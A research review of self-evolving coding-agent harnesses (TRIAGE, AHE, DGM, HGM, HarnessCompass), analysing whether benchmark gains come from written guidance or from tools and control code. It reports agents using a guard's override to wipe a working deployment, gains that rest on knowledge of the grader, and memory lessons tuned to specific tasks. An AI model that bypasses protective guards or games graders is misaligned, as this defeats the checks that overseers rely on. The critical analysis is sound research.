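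In the first round, the proposer added lessons to memory and wrote a rule into the task template that forbids changes to test files and explains why. The score on the evolution tasks rose to 62.5%. That is 12.5 of the 20 tasks, which suggests that the agent attempted each task twice. If so, it went from 4 successes in 40 attempts to 25. A rise that large is very unlikely to be chance, and the proposer changed no tools or hooks in that round, so the result is good evidence that text alone can produce a large gain. We can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the template and how much from the memory.

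The loop's record of this edit is less convincing. The proposer predicted that the rule would fix 16 tasks, but the later check counted only one confirmed fix and four misses among them. These counts are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than 50 points, since those 16 tasks made up nearly all the failures. The check still marked the edit as "confirmed" because the overall score had improved.

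In the second round, the proposer added a hook that runs before each call to the model. It searches the last six messages for phrases such as "git diff" or "the fix is complete", which suggest that the agent is about to submit. If it finds such a phrase but no sign of a test run, it inserts a reminder to build the project and run the failing test, with example commands. The agent can ignore the reminder. The check is crude, because it treats "failed" or "error:" in any recent message as a sign of a test run.

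The score rose again, to 72.5%. That is four more successes in 40 attempts, which could easily be chance. If the hook did help, both code and text contributed, since the code chooses when to repeat advice that the prompt already contained.

The third round extended the test-file rule to stored reference outputs, which some projects compare with a program's actual output. The score did not improve, so the loop kept the second version. That version solved 87.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 12.9% for the seed. Selection bias would normally make the held-out score lower than the 72.5% from evolution, but it was higher, so the edits weren't specific to the 20 tasks that produced them.

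### Knowledge of the grader

The test-file rule raises scores so much because of how the benchmark is built. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed group, bases each task on a pull request, a set of changes that a project has reviewed and merged. The builders separate its source changes from its test changes. To score an agent, the grader replaces the original source changes with the agent's patch.

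The builders also required every pull request to include changes to test files, so each task comes with a test patch that an agent's edits might conflict with. The developers who fixed these bugs therefore changed tests as part of the same work. The evolved C++ template forbids this: "Do NOT add new test cases, even to verify your fix".

Outside the benchmark, that would often be bad advice. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) had Claude Code review its own sessions and suggest changes to its harness. One suggestion, for the Astropy project, was the opposite rule: a bug fix should include a test that fails without the fix.

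Part of TRIAGE's gain therefore comes from knowledge of the grader. Yang and colleagues accept this and trust their comparisons between harnesses more than the absolute gains. The agent could not have learned this fact about the grader from its own attempts, because its patch looked fine at submission. The loop found it because the model that diagnosed failures had access to the grader's record of each stage, including stages where no tests had run.

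A grader that discarded an agent's test edits before applying its own would probably have given the seed a much higher score. We can't say how much of the 74-point gain would remain, but it could be a small part.

A few lines of control code could also have fixed the problem by removing test files from every patch before submission, and the DGM's patch check enforces a similar rule in code. TRIAGE's design steers most edits toward text, so its use of a written rule doesn't show that a rule in code would have worked less well.

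### The failures that the rules repaired

Yang and colleagues argue that the C++ case is typical, and that the gains come mostly from repairing what they call execution defects. An execution defect is a failure that the agent could have avoided by acting differently at a step within its abilities, and that a rule written in advance could have prevented. Their main examples are editing test files, submitting code that does not compile, and submitting without running the relevant test. This definition somewhat favors the written-guidance view, because it excludes failures that only a new tool could repair.

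The better evidence comes from 256 held-out tasks that the evolved harnesses solved more often than the seed did. Yang and colleagues went back to the seed's attempts at those tasks and looked for two defects that a program can detect:

| Model | Tasks improved | Patch touched a test file | Build broke without a test edit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142 | 94% | 1% | 4% |
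| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81 | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33 | 21% | 27% | 52% |

With Haiku and DeepSeek, the seed had nearly always made a mistake that a written rule could address. But these percentages don't prove that the mistake caused the failure, since a patch can edit a test file without conflicting with the grader's changes and fail for another reason. The table would be more informative if it also showed how often the seed edited test files on tasks that did not improve.

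Across the 24 combinations of language and model, the seed's rate of detected defects correlates strongly with the gain (r = 0.81). Within models, the correlation is 0.85 for Haiku, 0.54 for DeepSeek and 0.12 for GPT-5-mini, so differences between the models contribute a good deal to the overall figure.

Yang and colleagues also report that the most common defect depends on the language. Code that fails to compile makes up 70% of the defects they detected in C++ and under 10% in Go. However, their build detector counts any patch that prevents the tests from being built, and in a compiled language a collision over test files can do that too. They report that nearly every broken build with Haiku came from a test edit, and the worked C++ case shows the same pattern. Different languages may need different rules, but this measure probably overstates that need.

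Such rules can't prevent many failures. In 38.7% of the 4,582 failed attempts that the loop diagnosed, the patch applied properly and ran against the target tests but was wrong. Advice about compiling and testing may help the agent catch some of these errors, but it can't supply a correct understanding of the bug.

The loop also failed at a task that seems well suited to written memory. Yang and colleagues altered an environment so that running the tests produced an error that named the remedy, to see whether the loop would record that remedy. It wrote its usual general advice instead, and the held-out scores fell slightly, from 78.3% to 76.1% in one version and from 76.1% to 71.7% in another. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loop is good at recalling familiar working habits but has not been shown to discover new facts about an environment. The test-file rule is a partial exception,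 because the collision is a peculiarity of the grader, but there the loop had the grader's records and the same failure appeared in most of the tasks.

### Ten guidelines and no new code

The clearest test of text on its own uses a harness with no hooks, added tools or language-specific commands. Yang and colleagues had a model condense the memory lessons from all the languages into ten general guidelines, added these to the seed as memory, and ran it with DeepSeek on the held-out tasks. This is close to a swap-in test, although the guidelines are a rewritten mixture rather than the memory of any one evolved harness.

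They measured how much of each language's original gain the guidelines recovered:

retention = (u − m)/(n − m)

Here m is the seed's score, n is the score of the harness evolved for that language, and u is the score with the ten guidelines. A retention of 1 means the guidelines scored as high as the full harness.

| Language | Gain from its own harness | Retention | Implied gain from the guidelines |
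|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 20.4 points | 1.13 | about 23 points |
| Go | 14.8 points | 1.08 | about 16 points |
| Java | 30.0 points | 0.68 | about 20 points |
| C++ | 31.4 points | 0.65 | about 20 points |
| TypeScript | 19.3 points | 0.48 | about 9 points |

In Go and JavaScript, ten sentences did as well as everything the loop had built. In the other three languages, they fell 10 or 11 points short. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to missing details, such as the commands that build a project and run its tests. That explanation is reasonable, because 20% to 40% of the instructions in the evolved harnesses include something specific to the language. But the gains have standard errors of 7 to 9 points, so the shortfall in any one language could be largely noise.

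The missing details are also mostly text. The C++ memory lists `make` and `ctest`, while the Go memory lists `go build` and `go vet`. Adding these details makes the harness's advice more specific, but the model still works through the same shell.

All ten guidelines are procedural instructions, such as keeping changes small, starting from the failing test, compiling before submission and adding new files to the patch. Two are meant to prevent problems with grading by forbidding the agent to change test files or rename existing files. None restates the goal, which remains in the seed's task text. The closest tells the agent to implement every change that an issue requires, which only reminds it to finish the task it was given.

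Harnesses also carried over between languages. With DeepSeek, Yang and colleagues took the finished harness from each of five languages and ran it unchanged on the other four, for 20 pairs. The transferred harness beat the seed in 18 pairs, and the average retention was 0.63. In six pairs it recovered the full gain or more. The C++ harness, for example, worked better on TypeScript than the harness evolved for TypeScript, with a retention of 1.50. So the loop doesn't necessarily find the best written guidance for a language, which is unsurprising after three rounds on 20 tasks.

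The worst pair was the JavaScript harness on TypeScript, with a retention of −2.30. Given a seed score of 44.2% and an original gain of 19.3 points, that retention implies a score of about zero. Yang and colleagues explain that the JavaScript harness has no instruction to check types. TypeScript's test runners often skip type checking, but the grader does it, so a patch can pass local tests and then fail to build.

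But a missing instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the seed lacks it too and still solved 44.2%. Something in the JavaScript harness must have made the agent worse, perhaps advice about files or submission that doesn't suit TypeScript projects. Written guidance can evidently do a lot of harm in the wrong setting.

### Python and GPT-5-mini

The evolved harnesses brought no gain in Python with any model, and little or none in any language with GPT-5-mini. Yang and colleagues think both results fit their account, because the harness had little to repair in either case. Only 5.6% of the seed's attempts in Python had a detected defect, the lowest rate of the eight languages. GPT-5-mini also made few of these mistakes, and its evolved memory contains no rule about test files.

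They worked out these explanations after seeing the results, so the two nulls are consistent with the account but don't test it. The null on Python may also have arisen because the Python tasks are easier for these models, or because the models saw some of the fixes in training. Yang and colleagues' three seed agents solved 68% to 75% of the Python tasks but only 3% to 46% in other languages. The Python tasks probably come from an older set, SWE-bench Verified. Multi-SWE-bench covers seven languages, not including Python, but the paper that introduced it also reports scores on 500 Python tasks, the same number as in SWE-bench Verified.

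Bad edits are probably not the main reason GPT-5-mini gained so little, although it wrote its own. The mini-SWE-agent harness, whose guidance was written by people, added 30 points to the seed's score with Haiku but under 3 with GPT-5-mini, averaged over all eight languages. GPT-5-mini may already follow the habits this guidance describes, or it may not benefit from being told about them.

If no edited version matches the seed on the evolution tasks, the selection rule makes the loop return the seed, so some of the near-zero results may come from loops that produced only harmful edits. The rule does not prevent losses on new tasks, such as DeepSeek's 7-point drop in Python. The loop ran only once for each language and model, so nobody knows how often a second run would find the same useful rules.

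### Tests of written guidance and tools outside the main grid

Yang and colleagues ran one small experiment to test whether a lack of new tools had limited the loop. They gave the seed a ready-made tool for finding duplicated code and let the loop continue. Without the tool, the score rose from 11.1% to 22.2%. With it, the score fell to 9.3%, apparently because the agent used steps on the tool and the loop used rounds integrating it. They label this test as Haiku on C++, but the scores don't match the 12.9% and 87.1% of the main C++ run, so it must have used different tasks. The result shows that an unnecessary tool can get in the way, but it isn't evidence against a better file editor.

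Treude and Baltes tested individual edits more directly. They ran Claude Code with Opus 5.5 on 30 Python issues from SWE-bench Verified and had it propose harness changes after each session. They then tested 12 changes on later issues from the same projects, running about five sessions with each change and five without. One change was a note naming the correct test command for the SymPy project. In all five sessions without the note, the agent tried a command that wasn't installed, which it never did in the sessions with the note.

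Other notes worked only when they matched the problem. Given a list of tests that were already failing in Astropy, the agent stopped rerunning them on the original code to check whether its edits had caused the failures. In Sphinx, similar lists left out the failures the agent met, and it repeated the checks every time. One of the Sphinx lists also described any unlisted failure as the agent's fault. On an unrelated issue, four of five sessions then ran extra checks that none had run before, and the median time rose from 82 to 245 seconds.

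None of the changes consistently improved task success, and the number of successful sessions never differed by more than one. With five sessions on each side, only a very large effect would have been visible. The contrast with TRIAGE still makes sense, because the mistakes in Treude and Baltes's sessions mostly wasted a little time, whereas a test-file collision makes the whole attempt fail. A sentence of guidance can therefore raise a score by tens of points if it prevents such collisions, but may not change the score at all if it only saves time.

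Text and tools contributed more equally in a swap-in test outside coding. *EvoGroup* (2026) tested agents that serve several people in a shared context. Replacing the seed agent's prompt with the evolved one raised accuracy by 7.41 points, and replacing its tools with the evolved ones raised it by 10.90. The evolved memory added only 1.47 points, far less than the ten guidelines added in TRIAGE. Lessons in memory and rules in a prompt both reach the model as text, so that difference may depend more on where each loop put its advice than on what memory can do.

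## Whether a gain can be assigned to a single component

The most direct evidence about single components comes from swap-in tests by Lin and colleagues. Their loop, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), evolved a harness on Terminal-Bench 2. They then added the evolved harness's memory, tools, middleware and system prompt to the seed one at a time.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 4 easy | 55 medium | 30 hard |
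|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 69.7% | 87.5% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| Seed + memory | 75.3% | 50.0% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| Seed + tools | 73.0% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| Seed + middleware | 71.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| Seed + system prompt | 67.4% | 75.0% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
| Full evolved harness | 77.0% | 100.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from tools, middleware and memory, and that the system prompt alone makes the agent worse. They infer that "factual harness structure" carries over between tasks and models, while written strategy does not.

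The table doesn't support that contrast. The largest single gain came from memory, which consists of twelve written lessons, so a gain from outside the system prompt may still come from text.

### What the four components contained

The tools component is a single shell tool that grew over several rounds. An early edit let the model set a time limit for each command and explained how to recover when a command timed out. Later edits added a guard. Once the agent passes a check that resembles the grader's, the guard records the files that check used and blocks commands that would delete them.

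The loop wrote this guard after failures such as those on a task to write a program that renders a scene as an image. In both attempts, the agent produced a correct image, deleted it while tidying up, and failed, although the prompt already advised against destroying verified results. With the guard in place, the agent tried to delete the image again, received an error that named the protected file, and left it alone. Both attempts then passed. The loop had also added new prompt rules on the subject in that round, but the agent still tried the deletion. This is good evidence for the tools view, because code prevented a mistake that written advice had not.

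The first version of the guard accepted an override. On a web server setup task, the agent used it to wipe a working deployment, so a later edit removed the override for finished files.

The middleware includes the hook that forces a final check and a second hook that watches the agent's commands for seven risky patterns, such as checking that a file exists without checking what it contains. When the second hook detects a pattern, it shows the model a warning. At first the warning appeared after the command's output, and the agent often ignored it. The loop then moved it to the start of the model's next turn, and several failing tasks began to pass. This hook combines code that decides when to warn with the text of the warning.

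The twelve memory lessons deal with boundary cases, including how to cancel jobs still waiting in a queue. The loop wrote 68 lines of the system prompt in its first round. These lines form eight rules for the agent, such as establishing exactly what the task requires and not guessing a pattern from a few visible samples.

Those rules look more useful in the edit history than in the swap-in test. One task asks the agent to rebuild a database from a corrupted log. In one of its two attempts, the seed made up the missing rows from a guessed pattern, checked only that the number of rows was right, and failed. Both attempts passed after the first round of edits and in every later round. Lin and colleagues trace the improvement to four of the eight prompt rules. They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the rules helped, but the prompt evidently can help on some tasks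 even if it lowers the average.

### How much the scores can show

The four swap-in scores are too noisy to rank the components. Lin and colleagues do not state how many attempts each variant made, but it was probably one per task, because every swap-in score corresponds to a whole number of tasks, even within each difficulty group. The seed and the full harness had two attempts at each task, and their scores include half tasks, such as the seed's 3.5 out of 4 easy ones.

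If that reading is right, the seed solved 62 tasks on average, while the variants with memory, tools and middleware solved 67, 65 and 64. The variant with the evolved prompt solved 60. The standard error of each difference from the seed is up to about 6 points, or five tasks. The prompt's loss of 2.3 points is only two tasks, which is weak evidence that it does harm. Memory's gain of five tasks is also only about one standard error.

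The components were also tested on the same 89 tasks used to develop them, which may inflate the measured gain from memory in particular. A lesson about cancelling queued jobs could provide most of the solution to one task and be useless on the other 88. The proposer's instructions forbid task-specific logic, but a lesson that doesn't name a task can still apply to only one.

Lin and colleagues tested only the whole harness on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where its success rate barely changed. They point to gains on the Django and Sphinx projects, but these amount to about four tasks and one task respectively, and the harness lost about four tasks across three smaller projects. Token use changed more clearly, with the evolved harness using 12% fewer tokens than the seed. They credit tools, middleware and memory with this reduction, but without swap-in tests on this benchmark, we can't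 tell which component produced it.

### Two loops that edit only text

Lin and colleagues also compared AHE with two methods that don't change tools or control code. ACE builds a written playbook, which the model reads as it works. Training-Free GRPO adapts a reinforcement-learning method to change the prompt's text instead of the model's parameters. Both started from AHE's seed and learned from Terminal-Bench 2.

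| Harness | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified | Tokens per SWE-bench attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 69.7% | 75.2% | 526,000 |
| ACE | 68.9% | 74.6% | 679,000 |
| Training-Free GRPO | 72.3% | 74.2% | 582,000 |
| AHE | 77.0% | 75.6% | 461,000 |

Lin and colleagues attribute AHE's lead to its access to tools, middleware and memory, which they say the other two methods leave untouched. The other methods do leave tools and middleware untouched, but ACE's playbook is much like AHE's memory, since both consist of written lessons. The playbook lowered the score by 0.8 points, while the memory raised it by 5.6. If those differences are real, they show that the content of the lessons matters, but they provide little evidence about code.

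AHE's 4.7-point lead over Training-Free GRPO on Terminal-Bench 2 is also uncertain, with a standard error of up to about 4 points. AHE's 77.0% is the best of ten scores, so selection biases it upward, and Lin and colleagues do not report how many candidates the other two methods could choose from. Training-Free GRPO scored slightly higher than the seed with evolved middleware and slightly lower than the seed with evolved tools, so a text-only method did about as well as either code component alone.

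On SWE-bench, both text-only methods used more tokens than the seed and scored slightly lower. Lin and colleagues argue that text learned on one benchmark adds tokens to every call on another without improving the agent's behaviour. But the extra text can't be the whole explanation, because AHE's harness also contains a longer prompt and twelve lessons, and it used fewer tokens than the seed.

### What the proposer predicts

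AHE's record of its edits includes the proposer's predictions of which tasks the edits would fix or break. Lin and colleagues scored these predictions over nine rounds, using precision (the share of predicted changes that occurred) and recall (the share of actual changes that the proposer had predicted).

| Prediction | Precision | Recall | Random precision | Random recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
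| Tasks the edits will fix | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits will break | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

The proposer was about five times better than chance at predicting fixes, so its edits often addressed a real cause of failure. It was poor at predicting harm. Only 5 of its 43 warnings that a task would break were correct, and it missed 40 other tasks that did break. A record of such predictions will therefore tend to overstate what an edit contributes, because it includes many of the benefits and few of the losses.

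The record also cannot separate the effects of edits made in the same round. The proposer expected the guard against deletion and the accompanying prompt rules to fix the same four tasks, so when one of those tasks began to pass, the result confirmed both predictions equally. The record can omit a real benefit, too, as it did when the proposer left the database task off the list of tasks it expected its first prompt edit to fix.

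### Why the single gains do not add up

The gains from memory, tools and middleware sum to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to redundancy. Memory, middleware and the system prompt all push the agent towards a final round of checking, so with all of them installed it repeats checks and runs short of turns on long tasks. The agent solved 19 of the 30 hard tasks with memory alone, but averaged 16 with the full harness.

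This explanation is plausible, but the overall scores provide little support for it. The sum of 11.1 leaves out the system prompt. Counted in tasks, the four changes are +5, +3, +2 and −2, which sum to 8, while the full harness gained 6.5. A gap of one and a half tasks could easily be noise. Leaving out the prompt gives a larger gap of 3.8 points, but its standard error is up to about 11 points because it combines the errors in all the scores. The data are consistent with the four components overlapping heavily or simply adding up.

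Interactions between components would still change how much of the gain should be credited to each. Suppose a seed scores 70, and adding either a written reminder to run the tests or a hook that runs them automatically raises the score to 75. Adding both also gives 75, because either one is enough. A swap-in test credits each part with 5 points, which adds up to twice the real gain. A leave-one-out test credits neither, because the score stays at 75 when only one is removed.

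Suppose an evolved prompt explains how to use an evolved tool. The seed again scores 70. Adding only the prompt lowers the score to 68, because the prompt refers to a tool the seed doesn't have. Adding only the tool raises the score to 72, and adding both raises it to 76. A swap-in test makes the prompt look harmful, although the finished agent would lose 4 points without it.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, credits each part with the average amount it adds across all possible orders of installation. In the second example, the prompt adds −2 if installed before the tool and 4 if installed after it, so its credit is 1. The tool adds 2 if installed first and 8 if installed second, so its credit is 5. The credits always sum to the total gain.

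| Example | Part | Swap-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant parts, total gain 5 | Reminder | +5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| | Hook | +5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Dependent parts, total gain 6 | Prompt | −2 | +4 | +1 |
| | Tool | +2 | +8 | +5 |

AHE's evolved prompt may resemble the prompt in the second example. Lin and colleagues say that the agent's ability to follow the prompt's rules depends on the other three components. If so, the prompt's score in isolation is a poor measure of what it adds to the finished agent. A leave-one-out test would measure that directly, but they did not run one.

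For n components, let v(S) be the score of the seed with a set S of evolved components installed. The Shapley credit of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. With two components, this is the simple average used above. With four, each can be present or absent, so the formula needs scores for 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Lin and colleagues report six of them: the seed, the four single additions and the full harness.

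Those six scores determine only part of each credit. With four components, the swap-in and leave-one-out results each have a weight of 1/4. The other half comes from the component's effect when one or two others are already present. For the prompt, only the swap-in result is known, at −2.3 points. Its credit would still be positive if it added more than about 0.8 points on average in the remaining cases.

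Two of the missing configurations would best test whether the gains come from tools or from written guidance. One is the seed with the evolved memory and prompt but no new code, and the other is the seed with the evolved tools and middleware but without the evolved memory or prompt. Even that comparison would not fully separate code from text, because the tools and middleware include some text in their descriptions and warnings.

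The full set of tests, with one attempt at each task in all 16 configurations, would take 1,424 attempts, compared with 1,780 for the original run's ten rounds of two attempts per task. The results would also be less noisy than a single swap-in test, because each component's credit draws on all 16 scores. The standard error of each credit would be at most about 2.7 points, compared with about 6.7 for the difference between two configurations with one attempt per task each. That would be enough to detect a large contribution, but not to tell whether the prompt helps by a point or two.

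### Removing parts from a hand-built harness

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from a complete harness and removed parts of it. People designed this harness, so the study doesn't measure the gains from self-editing, but it tests similar components on far more tasks. It covers four models and two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). Three of the models belong to the Nemotron-3 family and differ mainly in size.

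One test replaced a set of tools for reading, editing and searching files with a plain shell. Another removed the planning component, which makes the model write a plan and keep it up to date. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the harness with and without each component.

| Model | File tools, SWE-bench | File tools, Terminal-Bench | Planning, SWE-bench | Planning, Terminal-Bench |
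|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +15.0 | +10.1 | +11.6 | +4.5 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | +1.6 | +4.5 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | −3.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | +23.2 | −6.7 | −0.4 | −2.2 |

Five of these sixteen differences are statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Four are effects of the file tools, on both benchmarks for the 30B model and on SWE-bench for the 550B and Mistral models. The fifth is the effect of planning on SWE-bench for the 30B model. The tools can therefore help a great deal, but they made the 550B model slightly worse and helped Mistral on only one benchmark.

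Even the large effects don't separate the contribution of tools from that of text. When Fan and colleagues removed the file tools, they also changed the instructions that describe the interface. The agent also lost the automatic check that reports errors after an edit and the rule that it must read a file before changing it. They caution that the test measures this whole interface. Removing planning likewise takes away instructions, a reminder, the plan shown on later turns and the tool that updates the plan.

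Some of the loss from removing the file tools came from how the harness handled mistakes. On Terminal-Bench, the 30B model kept calling tools that no longer existed, and 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call. The average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. The loss might have been much smaller if the harness had returned an error and let the model try again. In that case, part of the gain attributed to the file tools would be due to the control code that decides when to end a run.

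Their tests of context management, which shortens the conversation when it grows too long, come closer to isolating control code. The four management methods raised the SWE-bench score by an average of 35.7 points across the models with a window of 32,000 tokens, and by 2.7 points with 128,000 tokens. Without management, a run stops when it exceeds the window. The gain was larger with the smaller window because this happened far more often there, in 78.7% of SWE-bench runs compared with 8.7% at the larger size.

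One pair of management methods isolates the effect of an added tool fairly well. Both replace old tool output with short notes, but only one gives the model a tool for retrieving the original text. Over 32 comparisons, the version with retrieval scored higher in 15, lower in 14 and the same in 3. Most models rarely called the retrieval tool, so its lack of benefit is unsurprising.

Fan and colleagues removed planning and the file tools separately but never together, so they can't tell whether each makes up for the absence of the other.

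### A code track and a text track

HarnessCompass, another loop that starts with only a shell, comes closer to comparing code and text directly. *HARNESS COMPASS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides AHE's editable components into a structural track, which contains tool code, middleware and sub-agents, and a guidance track, which contains the system prompt, tool descriptions, skills and memory. AHE's best single component would count as guidance under this division.

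In each round, two proposers start from the same harness, one editing only the structural track and the other only the guidance track. The loop tests both versions and keeps the better one as the base. A model then adds any edits from the other version that look useful and independent. A rule called the generalization gate rejects edits that name a particular task, test or private function. It also rejects code whose only effect is to show the model advice, which would exclude much of AHE's warning middleware.

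Zhang and colleagues evolved the harness on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested it on the other 450. They used GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning turned off, which probably explains why their seed scored so much lower than AHE's seed on the same benchmark. They also ran AHE and added the main features of their own loop in stages. In the table, "agent feedback" means the agent's reports on what made the harness hard to use.

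| Harness | Rounds | 50 evolution tasks | 450 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0 | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 20 | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| Gate only | 2 | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Gate and agent feedback | 12 | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Gate, feedback and merged tracks | 5 | 66.0% | 60.4% |

On the new tasks, the full method beat the seed by 8.8 points, with a standard error of at most about 2.3, so chance can't explain the gain. The gate alone accounts for 6.8 of those points. But the gate is a rule about which edits the loop may make, and the harness that passed it could contain both code and text. These stages therefore show which features of the search are useful without identifying the useful parts of the harness.

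The loop must have produced the missing evidence. In the first round, both tracks start from the seed, so their scores would compare a harness with only new code to one with only new text. Zhang and colleagues publish neither score and don't report which track won each round. Counting the edits in the finished harness wouldn't show which component produced the gain, because the merging step deletes written advice whenever code already enforces the same behaviour, and that rule alone could explain a high share of code.

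Their results also weaken the case for drawing strong conclusions from AHE's swap-in scores. In this run, AHE gained 9 points on the tasks it had learned from and only about 3 on new ones. Zhang and colleagues also examined the memory from a run without the gate and found lessons that named individual tasks and described the required fix. One specified which method of SymPy's vector class to repair first. Such a memory could greatly raise scores in a swap-in test on the original tasks without helping on others. AHE's twelve lessons may be more general, but Lin and colleagues' test on the original 89 tasks can't show that.

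### Components that depend on a router

A single score for a component also averages over tasks it helps and tasks it harms. In *Object-Oriented Harness*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) cite AHE's memory, which raised the score on hard tasks and lowered it on easy ones. The easy group has only four tasks, so that loss is weak evidence. They propose evolving several specialised harnesses that inherit shared code from one another, and letting a router choose one for each task.

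Li and colleagues tested this on business workflows, office files and general tool use, but didn't use a code-repair benchmark. A specialised harness may change prompts, tools and control code together, so their results don't compare those parts. The results do provide a measured example of components that depend on each other, because the researchers kept one set of evolved harnesses and changed only the information available to the router.

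| Benchmark | Base harness | Router sees the task | Router also sees the base harness's attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 61.3% | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Workspace-Bench | 24.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |
| Toolathlon-GYM | 31.4% | 33.3% | 37.7% |

On AutomationBench, the specialised harnesses added 3.6 points with the first router and 16.2 with the second. The harnesses were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the router, but neither router could have added anything without several harnesses to choose from. Seeing the earlier attempt helped the router because many of these harnesses repair faults that the task description doesn't reveal, such as a required change that the agent never saved. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, because the score did not improve when Li and colleagues ran the base harness two or five times and had a model pick the best attempt.

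The second router had almost no advantage on Workspace-Bench, where the harnesses specialise in types of output, such as documents and spreadsheets, and the task description already states which type is needed. The same additional information improved results by 12.6 points on AutomationBench and 0.5 on Workspace-Bench. That difference is large, although the figures come from single runs.

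## How the starting agent, the proposer and the model decide which parts help

The DGM's developers credit tools and control code for most of their agent's gain, whereas nearly everything TRIAGE wrote was text. But the two loops started from different agents, gave their proposers different instructions and used different models. Each of these choices affects which edits can raise a score, so both results may be right.

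### What the seed lacks

A loop can repair only the faults that its seed has. Comparing the seed with a good hand-built harness that runs the same model on the same tasks gives a rough measure of those faults. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), OpenHands solved 51.0% of the DGM's 200 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's seed solved 20.0%, so the seed left about 31 points of the model's ability unused. The DGM's best agent recovered nearly all of those points, solving 50.0% of the tasks, two fewer than OpenHands. Zhang and colleagues chose OpenHands because it was the best open-source entry that the SWE-bench team had reproduced as of April 2025. They acknowledge that the best closed-source agents still scored higher than the DGM's best agent.

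Each loop mostly supplied what its starting agent lacked. The DGM's starting agent had more to gain from tool edits than from advice, because its editor could only overwrite whole files and its prompt already covered how to run the project's tests. TRIAGE's starting agent had no editor to repair and no advice about tests or builds.

The features that the DGM added were not new. SWE-agent, a hand-built harness from 2024, already had custom interfaces for navigating a repository and editing files, as Lin and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. The models that write the edits have probably seen such harnesses in their training data, so they may reproduce a known design instead of inventing one. Lin and colleagues deliberately use existing work in their own loop by having a separate agent write a few skills in the first round, based on the framework's source code and public references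 on coding agents. The proposer may later change or delete these skills.

A rediscovered feature is just as useful as an invented one, but it supports a narrower conclusion. We can conclude from the DGM's result that string replacement probably helps an agent that can only overwrite files, but not much about what the same search would add to an agent that already has a good editor. The DGM does sometimes surpass human designs, though, as on Polyglot, where its best agent clearly beat the hand-built Aider.

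### A stronger seed gains less

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, started a different search from the DGM's own seed. Their method, HGM, judges an agent mainly by how well its descendants do. For each agent it pools the test results of the agent and everything descended from it:

estimated potential = successes / (successes + failures)

Suppose an agent solves 4 of 10 tasks, and its two children solve 12 of 20 and 8 of 10. Together they solve 24 of 40, so the agent's estimated potential is 60%, although its own solve rate is 40%. HGM picks the next parent at random, weighted towards high estimates. Agents with few results keep a better chance of being picked because their estimates are less certain.

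GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5-mini attempted the tasks. The starting agent solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (40%). Each search was limited to 800 task attempts. HGM's best agent solved 34 tasks (56.7%), the DGM's solved 32 (53.3%) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent's solved 30 (50.0%). The Self-Improving Coding Agent's search broke down partway when its requests repeatedly exceeded the model's context window. The searches finished in the same order on Polyglot, which is some evidence that HGM's rule is better, but the two-task gaps on SWE-bench are well within sampling error.

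Wang and colleagues then improved the seed by hand until it solved 53.2% of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. From there, a run of 8,000 task attempts raised the score to 61.4%. That was half the earlier gain, with ten times as many attempts. The two runs used different sets of tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a smaller gain is what one would expect if much of the earlier gain came from repairing a weak starting point.

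In Xia and colleagues' tests of Live-SWE-agent, the tiny mini-SWE-agent scored 59.8% on the same 500 tasks with GPT-5-mini. HGM scored 61.4%, a difference of 1.6 points with a standard error of about 3. Settings such as reasoning effort may have differed between the two studies, but a long search seems to have brought an elaborate harness to about the same score that a very simple one already had.

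The results on new tasks are similar. Wang and colleagues tested HGM's agent on the 207 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that do not also appear in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the seed agent, a gain of 11 tasks that is only slightly larger than its standard error. SWE-agent with the same model solved 39.6%, one task fewer than HGM's agent.

The table compares the seed, a hand-built harness and the evolved harness in five cases. The hand-built harness is OpenHands for the DGM, Codex for AHE and mini-SWE-agent for the rest. The AHE row is a fair comparison only if Codex also ran on GPT-5.4.

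| Run | Seed | Hand-built | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAGE, C++ with Haiku | 12.9% | 61.9% | 87.1% |
| DGM, 200 SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| HGM, 500 SWE-bench tasks | 53.2% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | 71.9% | 77.0% |
| TRIAGE, Python with Haiku | 75.0% | 72.6% | 73.2% |

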